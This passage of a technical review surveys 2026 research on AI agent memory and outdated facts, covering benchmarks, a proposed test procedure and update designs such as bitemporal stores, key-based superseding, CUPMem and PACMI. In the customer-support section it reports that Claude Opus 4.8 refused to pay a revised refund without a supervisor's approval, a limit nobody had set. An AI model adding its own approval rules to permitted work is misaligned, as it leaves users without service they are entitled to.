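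The benchmark's highest scores came from CUPMem, a memory prototype by Chao and colleagues. It scored 68.0 per cent overall, with 75 to 91 per cent on questions about the old fact but only 32 and 43 per cent on ordinary requests. A system that doubted every remembered fact would show a similar pattern. CUPMem may well do something better, but testing that requires questions about unchanged facts.

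Some of the changes are also debatable. In one example, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be on holiday, so it would be sensible for an assistant to ask. A test with unchanged cases could include a user who was on holiday and then went home to Portland.

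Sun and He checked whether their system flags too many facts as outdated by testing it on ordinary questions from other collections of conversations. Flags on these questions are usually wrong, but some of the conversations contain real updates, so they treat the flag rate as an upper limit on the false alarm rate. Their method brought no gain on 120 harder cases that Claude wrote.

### What agents lose when they keep notes

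The plain models in the STALE results above read the conversation itself, although Chao and colleagues had to cut some unrelated sessions to fit it into GPT-4o-mini. Deployed assistants often can't read months of conversation directly, so they keep notes instead. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) measured how much relying on notes hurts performance on 78 questions about changed facts from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations. The agent read one session at a time, rewrote notes of at most 300 characters, and answered from the notes alone.

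GPT-5.4 answered 92 per cent of questions correctly with the conversation in view and 77 per cent with notes. It got 13 questions right with the conversation but wrong with the notes, and one the other way round, a split that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0033). Switching from the conversation to notes also lowered GPT-4.1's score from 91 to 64 per cent and GPT-4.1 mini's from 82 to 63 per cent.

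Longer conversations made the loss worse. On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy dropped from 68 to 28 per cent when the conversation grew from about 2 sessions to 48. Increasing the notes to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28 per cent, as the model gained four correct answers and lost four others. Patel concludes that a larger memory doesn't help, but with so few questions, the 95 per cent interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 22 percentage points to a gain of about 22.

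Forgetting may account for much of this. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. The right answer was the suburbs, so the notes had lost the fact entirely instead of keeping an old version. All the questions concern changed facts, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would have forgotten unchanged ones as often. It does show that the agents have little trouble with plain updates. Patel wrote conversations in which users stated each change explicitly, and the strongest models answered every question correctly when given the full text.

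*Ground Truth First* (2026) describes Patel's result as the decline of a single memory system. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten. Their benchmark, AgingBench, includes facts that never change alongside facts that do, and a fixed rule marks each answer, without a model as judge. It measures four forms of decline:

- Compression is the share of facts that have disappeared from the memory by the end.
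- Interference is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in the memory, as similar ones pile up around them.
- Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an old value.
- Maintenance is the extra loss of stored facts after an event such as replacing the model that writes the memory.

The table gives these losses as percentages for six of the systems, using GPT-6 Luna over 50 sessions. Lower is better.

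| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversation | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Memory repeatedly condensed to a fixed size | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |

The condensed memory gave an old value for 4 per cent of changed facts, the lowest rate in the column, but it had lost 97 per cent of its facts. A test limited to changed facts would have ranked it first. MemoryOS kept everything and gave an old value for 85 per cent of the changed facts.

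A stronger model reduces outdated answers only through the steps that the model performs. When Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna, SimpleMem, which uses the model to write its memory, went from giving old values for 43 per cent of changed facts to 9 per cent. The search over the raw conversation improved only from 57 to 54 per cent, because the new model still received whatever the search found.

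Zhu and colleagues run the agent in three ways to locate a fault. They first let it run normally, then give it the right items from its own memory, and finally give it the right passages from the original conversation. Suppose its accuracy in these runs is 50, 70 and 95 per cent. Search then accounts for 20 points of the loss and storage for 25. The remaining 5 points come from questions the agent gets wrong even when it has all the evidence.

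They also found that testing the agent with questions overstates how well it can use facts. Accuracy fell when the agent had to use a fact in a task, such as writing an email to "my gym", rather than answer a question about it. Most of the failed replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

### Walking by an outdated map

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tests agents in a game where a wrong move ends the episode, whereas a wrong answer in a conversation test only lowers the score. The agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid of ice and holes, and its memory contains one note per square, such as "safe to walk". Before the agent starts, 12 to 16 squares in one area change, which makes about 14 per cent of the notes wrong. The agent sees the whole current grid, so it could avoid every hole by ignoring the notes.

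The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent fell into a hole when the grid was given as text. For the filtered map, the model first compared the notes with the grid and removed those it judged outdated. Each figure comes from 250 episodes, five on each of 50 grids.

| Model | No memory | Outdated map | Filtered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 74.4 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0 | 49.6 | 31.2 |
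| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6 | 21.6 | 10.0 |

GPT-4o's rise from 28.0 to 74.4 per cent is too large to be luck. The difference would be about five standard errors even if the five attempts on each grid were counted as one. Deaths came after 8.5 steps on average, while successful crossings took 14.5. GLM-5.1's figures call for more caution, because at each of the three levels of change its success rate was the same with no memory as with either of two filters. This may be a copying error.

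The outdated map never did better than no memory in this table, but it hardly could have, since the grid already showed everything the map did. The experiment measures how much harm old notes can do when the agent can see the current grid, and leaves open whether a partly outdated map is worth having when the agent can see only the next square.

Filtering didn't make GPT-4o safe either. The agent still sometimes stepped into a hole after the misleading note was removed, and perfect labels for the outdated notes did no detectably better than the model's own filter.

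Finding the outdated notes was harder for models when Sun and Zhang showed the grid as a picture rather than as text. They score detection by F1, which combines the share of outdated notes a model flags with the share of its flagged notes that are outdated. With text, the four models in the table all averaged above 0.88. With pictures, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887 and GLM-5.1 only 0.067. Flagging every note would have scored about 0.25.

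False alarms help explain these scores. When shown pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92.5 per cent of the "safe" notes for squares that had become holes and 1.4 per cent of those for squares that were still safe. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5 and 5.0 per cent respectively, so the picture seems to have had almost no effect on its judgement, although it gave fluent reasons. In a small trial of navigation by picture, with 30 episodes per condition, filtering did not consistently help.

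### Agents that hold the right value and use another

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests agents that issue refunds, change server settings and arrange meetings. In the hardest tasks, a user agrees on a value in one episode and revises it in a later one, and the agent must then act on the latest value. A program checks the final state of a database, so the agent gets no credit for a good explanation. Without memory, agents almost never succeeded, which confirms that the value wasn't available anywhere else.

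The table gives success rates on these tasks, averaged over the three kinds of work.

| Memory | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over past episodes | 48 | 58 | 72 |
| Summary rewritten after each episode | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 91 | 97 | 90 |
| Whole history in order | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first round of experiments, with GPT-4.1 mini, the search found the latest value in 55 of the hardest tasks, and the agent acted on it in 30. The agent failed in the other 25 (45 per cent) because it didn't use the value. The success rates are consistent with a total of 60 tasks, which would mean about 5 more failures happened because the search missed the value.

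The 45 per cent figure is based on 55 tasks, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 32 to 59 per cent. It is also likely to be a little too high, because the program that checks whether the agent used a value looks for the exact text. In a sample of 100 episodes, a human reader disagreed with the program seven times, and each time the agent had used the value in another format.

"Ignored" also includes cases where the agent saw the new value but couldn't tell that it was current. The search often returned the old and new values together without dates, and the agent then picked the old one, averaged the two or asked for clarification. No model can reliably tell which of two undated refunds is current. When the same agent had the whole history in order, it nearly always succeeded, so much of this failure may come from how the memory presents its records.

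Mishra and Mishra also deliberately added outdated records to the customer-support memories, at rates of 10 and 30 per cent. At the higher rate, success with a hybrid of search and fact store fell by 25 percentage points (p = 0.030 after correction for multiple comparisons). Success with the fact store alone fell by 20 points (p = 0.013 before correction), but this was not significant after correction. Each condition had only ten series of five episodes, and a loss of 25 points is about five tasks, so the experiment provides some evidence of harm but a poor estimate of its size.

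Newer models did somewhat better, but the problem remained. In the customer-support tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75 per cent of the time with search, and every time with the summary, the fact store or the whole history. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75 per cent of the time even with the whole history. In its transcripts, it quoted the revised refund correctly but declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was the user's word. Scoring by task completion counts this caution as a memory failure.

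### A test procedure

A designer can combine these methods to test an agent before letting it rely on old records.

1. **Write each case twice.** In one version, the cyclist breaks a leg. In the other, the cyclist breaks a phone. Ask the same questions in both, and include propagated changes as well as direct ones. An agent that believes every record gets all the changed cases wrong and all the unchanged ones right, and an agent that doubts everything does the opposite. Averaging the two rates gives each of them 50 per cent.

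2. **Run every case with and without memory.** Then run it with the whole history in order. Success without memory means that the answer has leaked into the task. Failure with the whole history means that the model can't do the task or, like Claude Opus 4.8, won't.

3. **Vary the share of outdated records.** Use 0, 10, 30 and 50 per cent, for example. Replace current records instead of adding old ones, so that the memory stays the same size and any loss comes from the change in content.

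4. **Record where the current value got lost.** Check whether the agent stored it, retrieved it and used it. *StaleBench* (2026) gives every memory system the same stream of statements and scores the records it returns, which separates a poor search from a poor answer.

5. **Score detection and action separately.** Ask outright whether the fact still holds, then set a task in a fresh session and check what the agent did. Count acting on the old value, asking the user and doing nothing as different outcomes, because a wrong refund usually costs more than a question.

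Graders need to know which fact changed. Sun and He had models check finished answers for outdated assumptions, and on open-ended requests the models found at most 38 per cent of them. These assumptions can be unstated, as when a weekend plan depends on the user living in Seattle but doesn't name the city.

Step 3 shows how much outdated material the agent can tolerate. Suppose it succeeds on 40 per cent of tasks without memory, 90 per cent with a current record and 10 per cent with an outdated one. If a share x of the records is outdated, memory helps as long as

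90 · (1 − x) + 10 · x > 40,

which means x < 62.5 per cent. This assumes one record per task. In Sun and Zhang's game, the agent needs a dozen or more correct notes in a row and a single wrong one can kill it, so 14 per cent was already too much for GPT-4o.

The test also needs enough tasks to detect the harm. Suppose outdated records turn success into failure on 15 per cent of all tasks and failure into success on 5 per cent. Detecting this net loss of 10 points takes about 155 tasks, each run with and without the outdated records, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The tasks should come from separate histories, since one bad record in a shared memory can make several tasks fail at once.

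## Updating memory when facts change

In many of the failures described in the previous section, the agent had both the old fact and the new one in its prompt but used the old one. An agent can settle such a conflict when it writes the new fact to memory, when it searches its memory, or when it composes an answer.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she has moved from Seattle to Portland. If the assistant settles conflicts when it writes to memory, it looks for older records of her address and supersedes the Seattle record as it saves the new one. If it settles them when it searches memory, it keeps both records and ranks the newer one higher, or filters out the older one, each time it needs her address. If it does neither, it puts both records in the prompt and lets the language model choose.

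| Moment | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | One comparison or model call per new fact | The agent misses the conflict, or supersedes a fact that still holds |
| Searching | A date or label on each record, and sometimes a model call per question | Old facts that are still true drop out of the results |
| Answering | A fresh decision for every question | The model sees both facts and uses the old one |

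If the assistant needs the address 20 times, resolving the conflict between the old and new addresses when it writes to memory takes one decision instead of 20. But a mistake in that decision affects all 20 answers instead of just one.

### Leaving the choice to the model

Two studies from October 2026 show how often a model chooses wrongly when it sees both the old and new versions of a fact. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. For each of 74 questions, the prompt contained the new statement and three unrelated ones. The researchers then swapped one unrelated statement for the old version of the fact. Accuracy fell from 100 to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Whenever a model answered wrongly after the swap, it gave the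 old answer.

Retrieving more text lowered accuracy. On a set of 100 questions that included these 74, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45 per cent correctly with about 64 tokens of retrieved statements and 32 per cent with 512. The search returned the newest statement every time, so a better search could not have found anything more useful.

Many of the new statements contradict general knowledge. In one, Thomas Kyd replaces Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The model may prefer the old answer because it learned it in training. This effect could be smaller for a fact like a user's address, which the model wouldn't have learned in training.

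Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, avoided this problem by using invented facts, such as the time of a meeting with a colleague. When a keyword search returned old and new values together, 62.9 per cent of answers were correct. Telling the model to use the most recent dated line raised this to 65.4 per cent, while searching only the current facts raised it to 84.2 per cent. They used small answering models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model would probably follow the instruction better.

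### Discounting by age

A search can favour new facts with a simple rule that multiplies each record's relevance by a weight that halves at regular intervals. With a half-life of 30 days, a record that is t days old has a weight of 2^(−t/30). If a user mentioned a peanut allergy 300 days ago, the weight is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. When she asks for a dinner recipe, the allergy might have a relevance of 0.9 and yesterday's remark about liking noodles a relevance of 0.3. After weighting, the allergy scores 0.0009 and the remark about noodles 0.29, so the assistant may overlook the allergy and suggest a noodle dish that contains peanuts.

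Lengthening the half-life to three years keeps the allergy's weight at 0.83, but it also leaves an address that changed a month ago at 0.98, so the search barely distinguishes it from the new address. The allergy and the address need different half-lives because the address changes more often. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, in *When Facts Change*, study whether a fact's changeability can help models resolve conflicts between what they learned in training and newer text.

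Designers can also set a minimum weight, as in Deng and Sinchaisri's memory, which uses a half-life of 30 days and a floor of 0.15. Designers can discount contradicted records further, as *FadeMem* (2026) does to an older record when a language model judges that a newer one contradicts it. However, this extra reduction is smaller when the two records are closer in time. If a user gives the wrong address on Monday and corrects it on Tuesday, the wrong address loses little of its weight.

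### Two dates for every fact

Bitemporal storage records when a fact was true separately from when the agent learned it, because a single date can't show both. Valid time is the period when the fact was true, and transaction time is the period when the database treated it as current.

Suppose the user tells the assistant on 10 January that she lives in Seattle. She moves to Portland on 1 March but doesn't mention it until 20 April. The store then contains two records.

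| Fact | True from | True until | Stored on | Superseded on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Seattle | 10 January or earlier | 1 March | 10 January | 20 April |
| Lives in Portland | 1 March | – | 20 April | – |

The "true" columns show that she lived in Portland on 15 March. The assistant still sent a parcel to Seattle on 5 April because, as the last two columns show, that was the only address it had then. A store with only the recording dates would wrongly place her in Seattle until 20 April. If the store had only the dates of the move, the assistant would seem to have ignored an address it already had.

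*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial product that was an early system of this kind for language-model agents. Zep stores facts as links between people, places and things, each with the four dates in the table. When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related facts. If two contradict each other over the same period, Zep records the old fact as ending on the date the new one began, and keeps it as history.

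Zep did poorly on changes that users only implied. When Chao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the STALE benchmark, it scored 6.0 per cent with Zep and 8.7 per cent alone. A likely reason is that Zep doesn't detect the conflict between, say, a broken leg and a cycling habit, so it doesn't mark the old fact as ended. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) also criticises Zep for ignoring time when it searches. Zep's search results include each fact's dates, but the model has to use them correctly.

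The accuracy of the dates depends on how the agent fills them in. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), valid time typically starts on the date of the conversation. That would put the move to Portland on 20 April, and the assistant would again place her in Seattle on 15 March. To get this right, the agent has to extract "1 March" from what she said.

Information that arrives late can also undo a correct update. Suppose the assistant imports an email on 2 May in which the user gave her Seattle address in February. If the assistant always treats the last information to arrive as current, it will go back to the Seattle address. When Deng and Sinchaisri delivered updates in the wrong order for 30 per cent of their facts, the share of prompts that contained the current value and no old values or values for the wrong person fell by 13 percentage points.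 Ordering the updates by the date stated in each message restored the share to its previous level. Zep gives priority to information that arrived later, so it may be vulnerable to this error.

### Superseding old values by rule

To supersede a fact, an agent first has to recognise that a new one contradicts it. Similarity doesn't help much. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a service that runs on port 8000 and later on port 8080. The two sentences differ by only one number, while paraphrases of the same fact may share few words. On a set of labelled pairs, the average similarity to the original was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for duplicates.

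Yadav's system, MemStrata, instead compares the parts of a fact. It divides "the service runs on port 8080" into a subject (the service), a relation (runs on port) and an object (8080), and uses the subject and relation as a key. It then compares the incoming fact with current records, which needs no language model. If a record has the same key but a different object, the incoming fact supersedes it. If the object is also the same, the incoming fact is a duplicate, and if no record has that key, the fact is new.

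In four small tests of changing software facts, MemStrata answered 95 to 100 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 20 to 43 per cent for ordinary similarity search. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 15 to 40 per cent of the time with similarity search and at most 3 per cent of the time with MemStrata. Both took about 2.1 seconds to search, while versions that called a language model during the search took 16 to 18 seconds.

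The comparison favours MemStrata, which Yadav's company makes. The old and new sentences differed only in the value and had no dates, so the ordinary search could not identify the current one. The result shows how much knowing the order of arrival helps, and a fairer test would have given the other systems that order too.

The newest value may also be wrong. *MemTxn* (2026) uses a similar rule and states that it applies only where the order of statements decides which version counts. *TOKI* (2026) defines two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and relation but different objects, and the periods in which they hold overlap. In its example, a patient's record lists penicillin from March, and a later entry lists amoxicillin. But many patients take two medicines at once, so by this definition alone, adding a blood-pressure tablet would also contradict the penicillin record. The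 store therefore also needs to know which relations allow only one value.

### When the agent assigns the wrong key

Deng and Sinchaisri tested updating by key in an assistant that helps to complete unfinished messages, such as "the standup with Alex is at". They checked the facts that entered the prompt before the model wrote anything. With correct keys, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value. When the store ignored the keys, 70.3 per cent of prompts did.

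Once outdated facts were excluded, the choice of search method made little difference. A prompt counted as clean if it contained the current value and neither an old value nor one belonging to someone else with the same name. Plain keyword search over the current facts, with the names of the people in the conversation added, produced clean prompts 87.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for the study's own more elaborate ranking. Comparable searches that didn't check whether facts were still current put an old value in 78 to 80 per cent of prompts. Poikarayil and colleagues found that retrieving the new fact isn't enough if the old one comes with it, and these results suggest that updating the store helps more than improving the search.

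The update works only if the old and new facts get the same key. In a missed merge, they get different keys, so both stay in the current records. In a false merge, a new fact gets the key of some other fact and replaces it in the current records. For example, the agent might file "the meeting is now in room 4" under the key for the meeting's time, replacing the correct time. When Deng and Sinchaisri made 20 per cent of updates miss their key, 37 per cent of prompts contained an old value. When they sent 20 per cent of updates to a wrong key, the current value was lost for 22.5 per cent of questions.

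Language models misfiled more messages than a simple set of extraction rules did, and misfiling is the harmful kind of error. On messages that a model had reworded, the rules missed 245 keys but never assigned a wrong one, and 78.1 per cent of prompts were clean. Four language models missed only 5 to 25 keys but misfiled 13 to 93 messages, and 56.0 to 64.4 per cent of their prompts were clean. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, did worse than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

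These tests had a fixed list of six kinds of fact. LongMemEval has no such list, and on 32 of its questions about changed facts, each method gave the old and new statements the same key in at most two cases. The rule that worked perfectly with correct keys therefore almost never applied. The tested models were again small, and Deng and Sinchaisri don't rule out that a system trained to assign keys consistently would do better.

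### CUPMem and indirect changes

A key based on subject and relation can't connect a broken leg with a cycling habit, because the two facts have different relations. CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks for such indirect effects when it writes to memory. It sorts facts about the user into 33 slots, such as current health, commute and home location. Some slots hold only one current value and others can hold several, which avoids the problem with the two medicines.

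1. **Extract possible changes.** From the message about the accident, a language model extracts the new state of the user's health. It leaves out remarks about the past and anything that doesn't affect the present.
2. **Search for affected facts.** CUPMem collects existing records from the slot that changed and from slots that the change may affect, such as the commute. It adds a limited number of records from the rest of the memory in case the relevant one is filed elsewhere.
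3. **Label each old fact.** A language model decides whether to keep it, mark it as outdated, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. The cycling commute might be outdated while the user's new way of getting to work is unknown.
4. **Answer from permitted facts.** The assistant uses only current facts as the basis for its answer. Outdated facts serve as history, and if a question assumes one of them, CUPMem blocks the assumption.

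With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMem raised the score on STALE from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. It scored lowest on ordinary requests, where the assistant had to apply the change unprompted. On these, it scored 32 per cent for direct conflicts and 43 per cent for indirect ones.

Unknown values may explain some of the failures. If the assistant knows only that the user no longer cycles, it can avoid suggesting the bike but has little basis for another plan, so its answer may be vague, and the graders failed vague answers. But unknown values don't explain why CUPMem did worse on direct conflicts, where the new message usually includes the replacement value.

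### PACMI and dependent records

CUPMem uses a language model to guess which facts a change might affect. PACMI instead stores the connections between records as a graph. Suppose an assistant records that Hotel X has a room on 10 January, concludes from this that the user can walk to her conference, and so decides not to book a taxi. The assistant then learns that the hotel is sold out.

PACMI marks the hotel record as superseded and follows the links from it. A record that the old fact supported becomes "needs verification", so the assistant should check whether the user can still walk. A decision that used that record becomes "historical only". Everything else stays active, including records that resemble the hotel record but don't depend on it. If several paths lead to the same record, it gets the strongest of their labels.

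During a search, PACMI adds 0.12 to the score of active records and 0.04 to those that need verification. It subtracts 0.10 from historical records and 0.22 from superseded ones. For questions about the past, it favours historical and superseded records. Before the model answers, PACMI separately checks whether the question treats a superseded fact as current and, if so, adds the correct fact to the prompt.

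The paper tests this on 100 cases, each with one question about the present, one that relies on an outdated assumption and one about the past. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the number of extra model calls. The researchers used their own adaptations of CUPMem and of A-MEM, which links related notes. Their version of CUPMem doesn't search for indirect effects.

| Method | Present | Outdated assumption | Past | All | Extra calls |
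|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74 | 0 |
| Similarity and recency | 100 | 39 | 95 | 78 | 0 |
| Rewriting old records | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63 | 100 |
| Adapted CUPMem | 97 | 43 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Adapted A-MEM | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 400 |

PACMI made 3 errors in 300 questions and the adapted A-MEM made 29, a difference very unlikely to be chance. The 300 extra calls prevented 26 errors, or about one for every 12 calls. Most of this benefit came from checking the question's assumptions. Removing that check raised errors on questions with an outdated assumption from 3 to 50. Removing the spread of labels through the graph raised total errors only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057).

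The cases were too small for the graph to make much difference. Each had six old records, and the model usually saw five records per question, so the new fact was nearly always in the prompt regardless of the labels. With thousands of records, correct labels might matter more. The benchmark also supplied the links between records. A deployed assistant would have to infer them from conversations, and the paper doesn't test how well it could.

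The test also can't show whether PACMI labels records that the change didn't affect, because every dependent record in the test was affected. In the hotel example, the user might book a room next door and still be able to walk. The label "needs verification" is useful in such cases because it leaves the conclusion in place until someone checks it.

### Retiring facts that still hold

Wrongly retiring a valid fact is often worse than keeping an outdated one beside its replacement, because a model given both values may still answer with the right one. In Deng and Sinchaisri's store without keys, 154 prompts contained an old value. The 7-billion-parameter model repeated an old value in 45 answers (29 per cent) and the 3-billion-parameter model in 67 (44 per cent). If the current value is missing from the prompt, almost every answer will be wrong or incomplete. For these two models, wrongly retiring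 a fact therefore does roughly two to three times as much harm as missing an update.

How sure the agent should be before it retires a fact depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the fact no longer holds, a the cost of retiring it wrongly and b the cost of keeping it wrongly. Retiring the fact has the lower expected cost when p · b > (1 − p) · a, which means

p > a / (a + b).

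If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for a favourite café, the agent should retire the fact when p is above 0.5. Forgetting a real peanut allergy might be 99 times as bad as avoiding peanuts for no reason. The agent should then retire the allergy fact only when p is above 0.99, and otherwise ask the user.

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent can keep both values and mark them as contested. *LatticeMind* (2026) compares the evidence and dates for two claims about the state of a piece of software, and keeps the losing claim, marked as either contested or superseded. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) chooses between conflicting claims only when an agent reads the memory. It leaves the stored history unchanged, so the earlier claims are still available for a later correction.

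*MoM* (2026) tests this approach on 140 cases in which two reports place an object in different locations and nothing shows which is newer or more reliable. A later check reveals the right location. A memory that kept both reports until the check and then recorded the outcome answered correctly 97.9 per cent of the time after the check, compared with 57.1 per cent for one that kept the raw reports and chose between them for each question. Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, kept both reports as valid in only 10.7 per cent of cases and answered correctly 39.3 per cent of the time after the check.

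Two memories that appear to conflict should sometimes both be kept. *MemConflict* (2026) separates real changes and incompatible claims from preferences that hold only under certain conditions, as when someone drinks coffee in the morning and tea at night. Such cases are hard to spot from the wording. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector that looked for opposing words in stored memories found only 18 per cent of the conflicts.

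Other changes are temporary. The cyclist's leg will heal, and she may never tell the assistant that she is riding again. None of CUPMem's four labels means "suspended until July". If the assistant deleted the cycling habit, it would have no record to prompt a later question. With two-date storage, it could keep the habit as history, record the injury with an estimated end date, and ask when that date arrives whether she is riding again.

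### Keeping the original message

The agent can also misread the message. If a user says she is thinking about moving to Portland, the agent may record that she has moved and supersede her correct address. Shared names cause a similar problem. In conversations from a public collection, Deng and Sinchaisri found that 54.3 per cent of prompts about a speaker with a shared first name included a fact about someone else with that name. If the store treats the two as one person, news about one could supersede a fact about the other.

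Storing the original message with the extracted fact remedies both errors. Zep links each fact to the message it came from, so anyone who suspects a mistake can check the original. MemStrata also shows the answering model the original sentence instead of the extracted subject, relation and object, because Yadav found that answers got worse when the model saw only those parts.

A mistaken update is also easier to undo if the agent marks old records as superseded instead of rewriting them. In PACMI's tests, rewriting old records lowered accuracy on questions about the past to 42 per cent, because the earlier values no longer existed. Deng and Sinchaisri distinguish superseding a record from deleting it at the user's request. A superseded address is still in the store, so if the user asks the agent to forget it, the agent has to erase the record and anything derived from it.

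### Checking before a costly action

An agent can't update its memory if nobody tells it that a fact has changed. Before an action that could cause a large loss if the fact is outdated, the agent can check with whoever holds the current version, which may be another program or the user. Checking is worthwhile when the probability that the record is outdated, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the cost of checking. If an address has a 2 per cent chance of being outdated and a misdirected parcel would cost $500, the expected loss is $10, which is almost certainly more than the cost of asking the user, "Should this still go to your Portland address?"

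A post on tianpan.co (2026) suggests that when an agent stores a fact from another program, such as a customer database, it should also store the source's version number. Before using the memory, the agent compares that number with the current one and reloads the fact if they differ. The database can also notify the agent when a customer's details change, and the agent then marks the affected memories for checking. The post offers no tests of either method, but both resemble established ways of keeping copies of databases up to date. Both still depend on someone updating the source, so if a customer moves without telling the company, the address will be wrong in both the database and the agent's memory.
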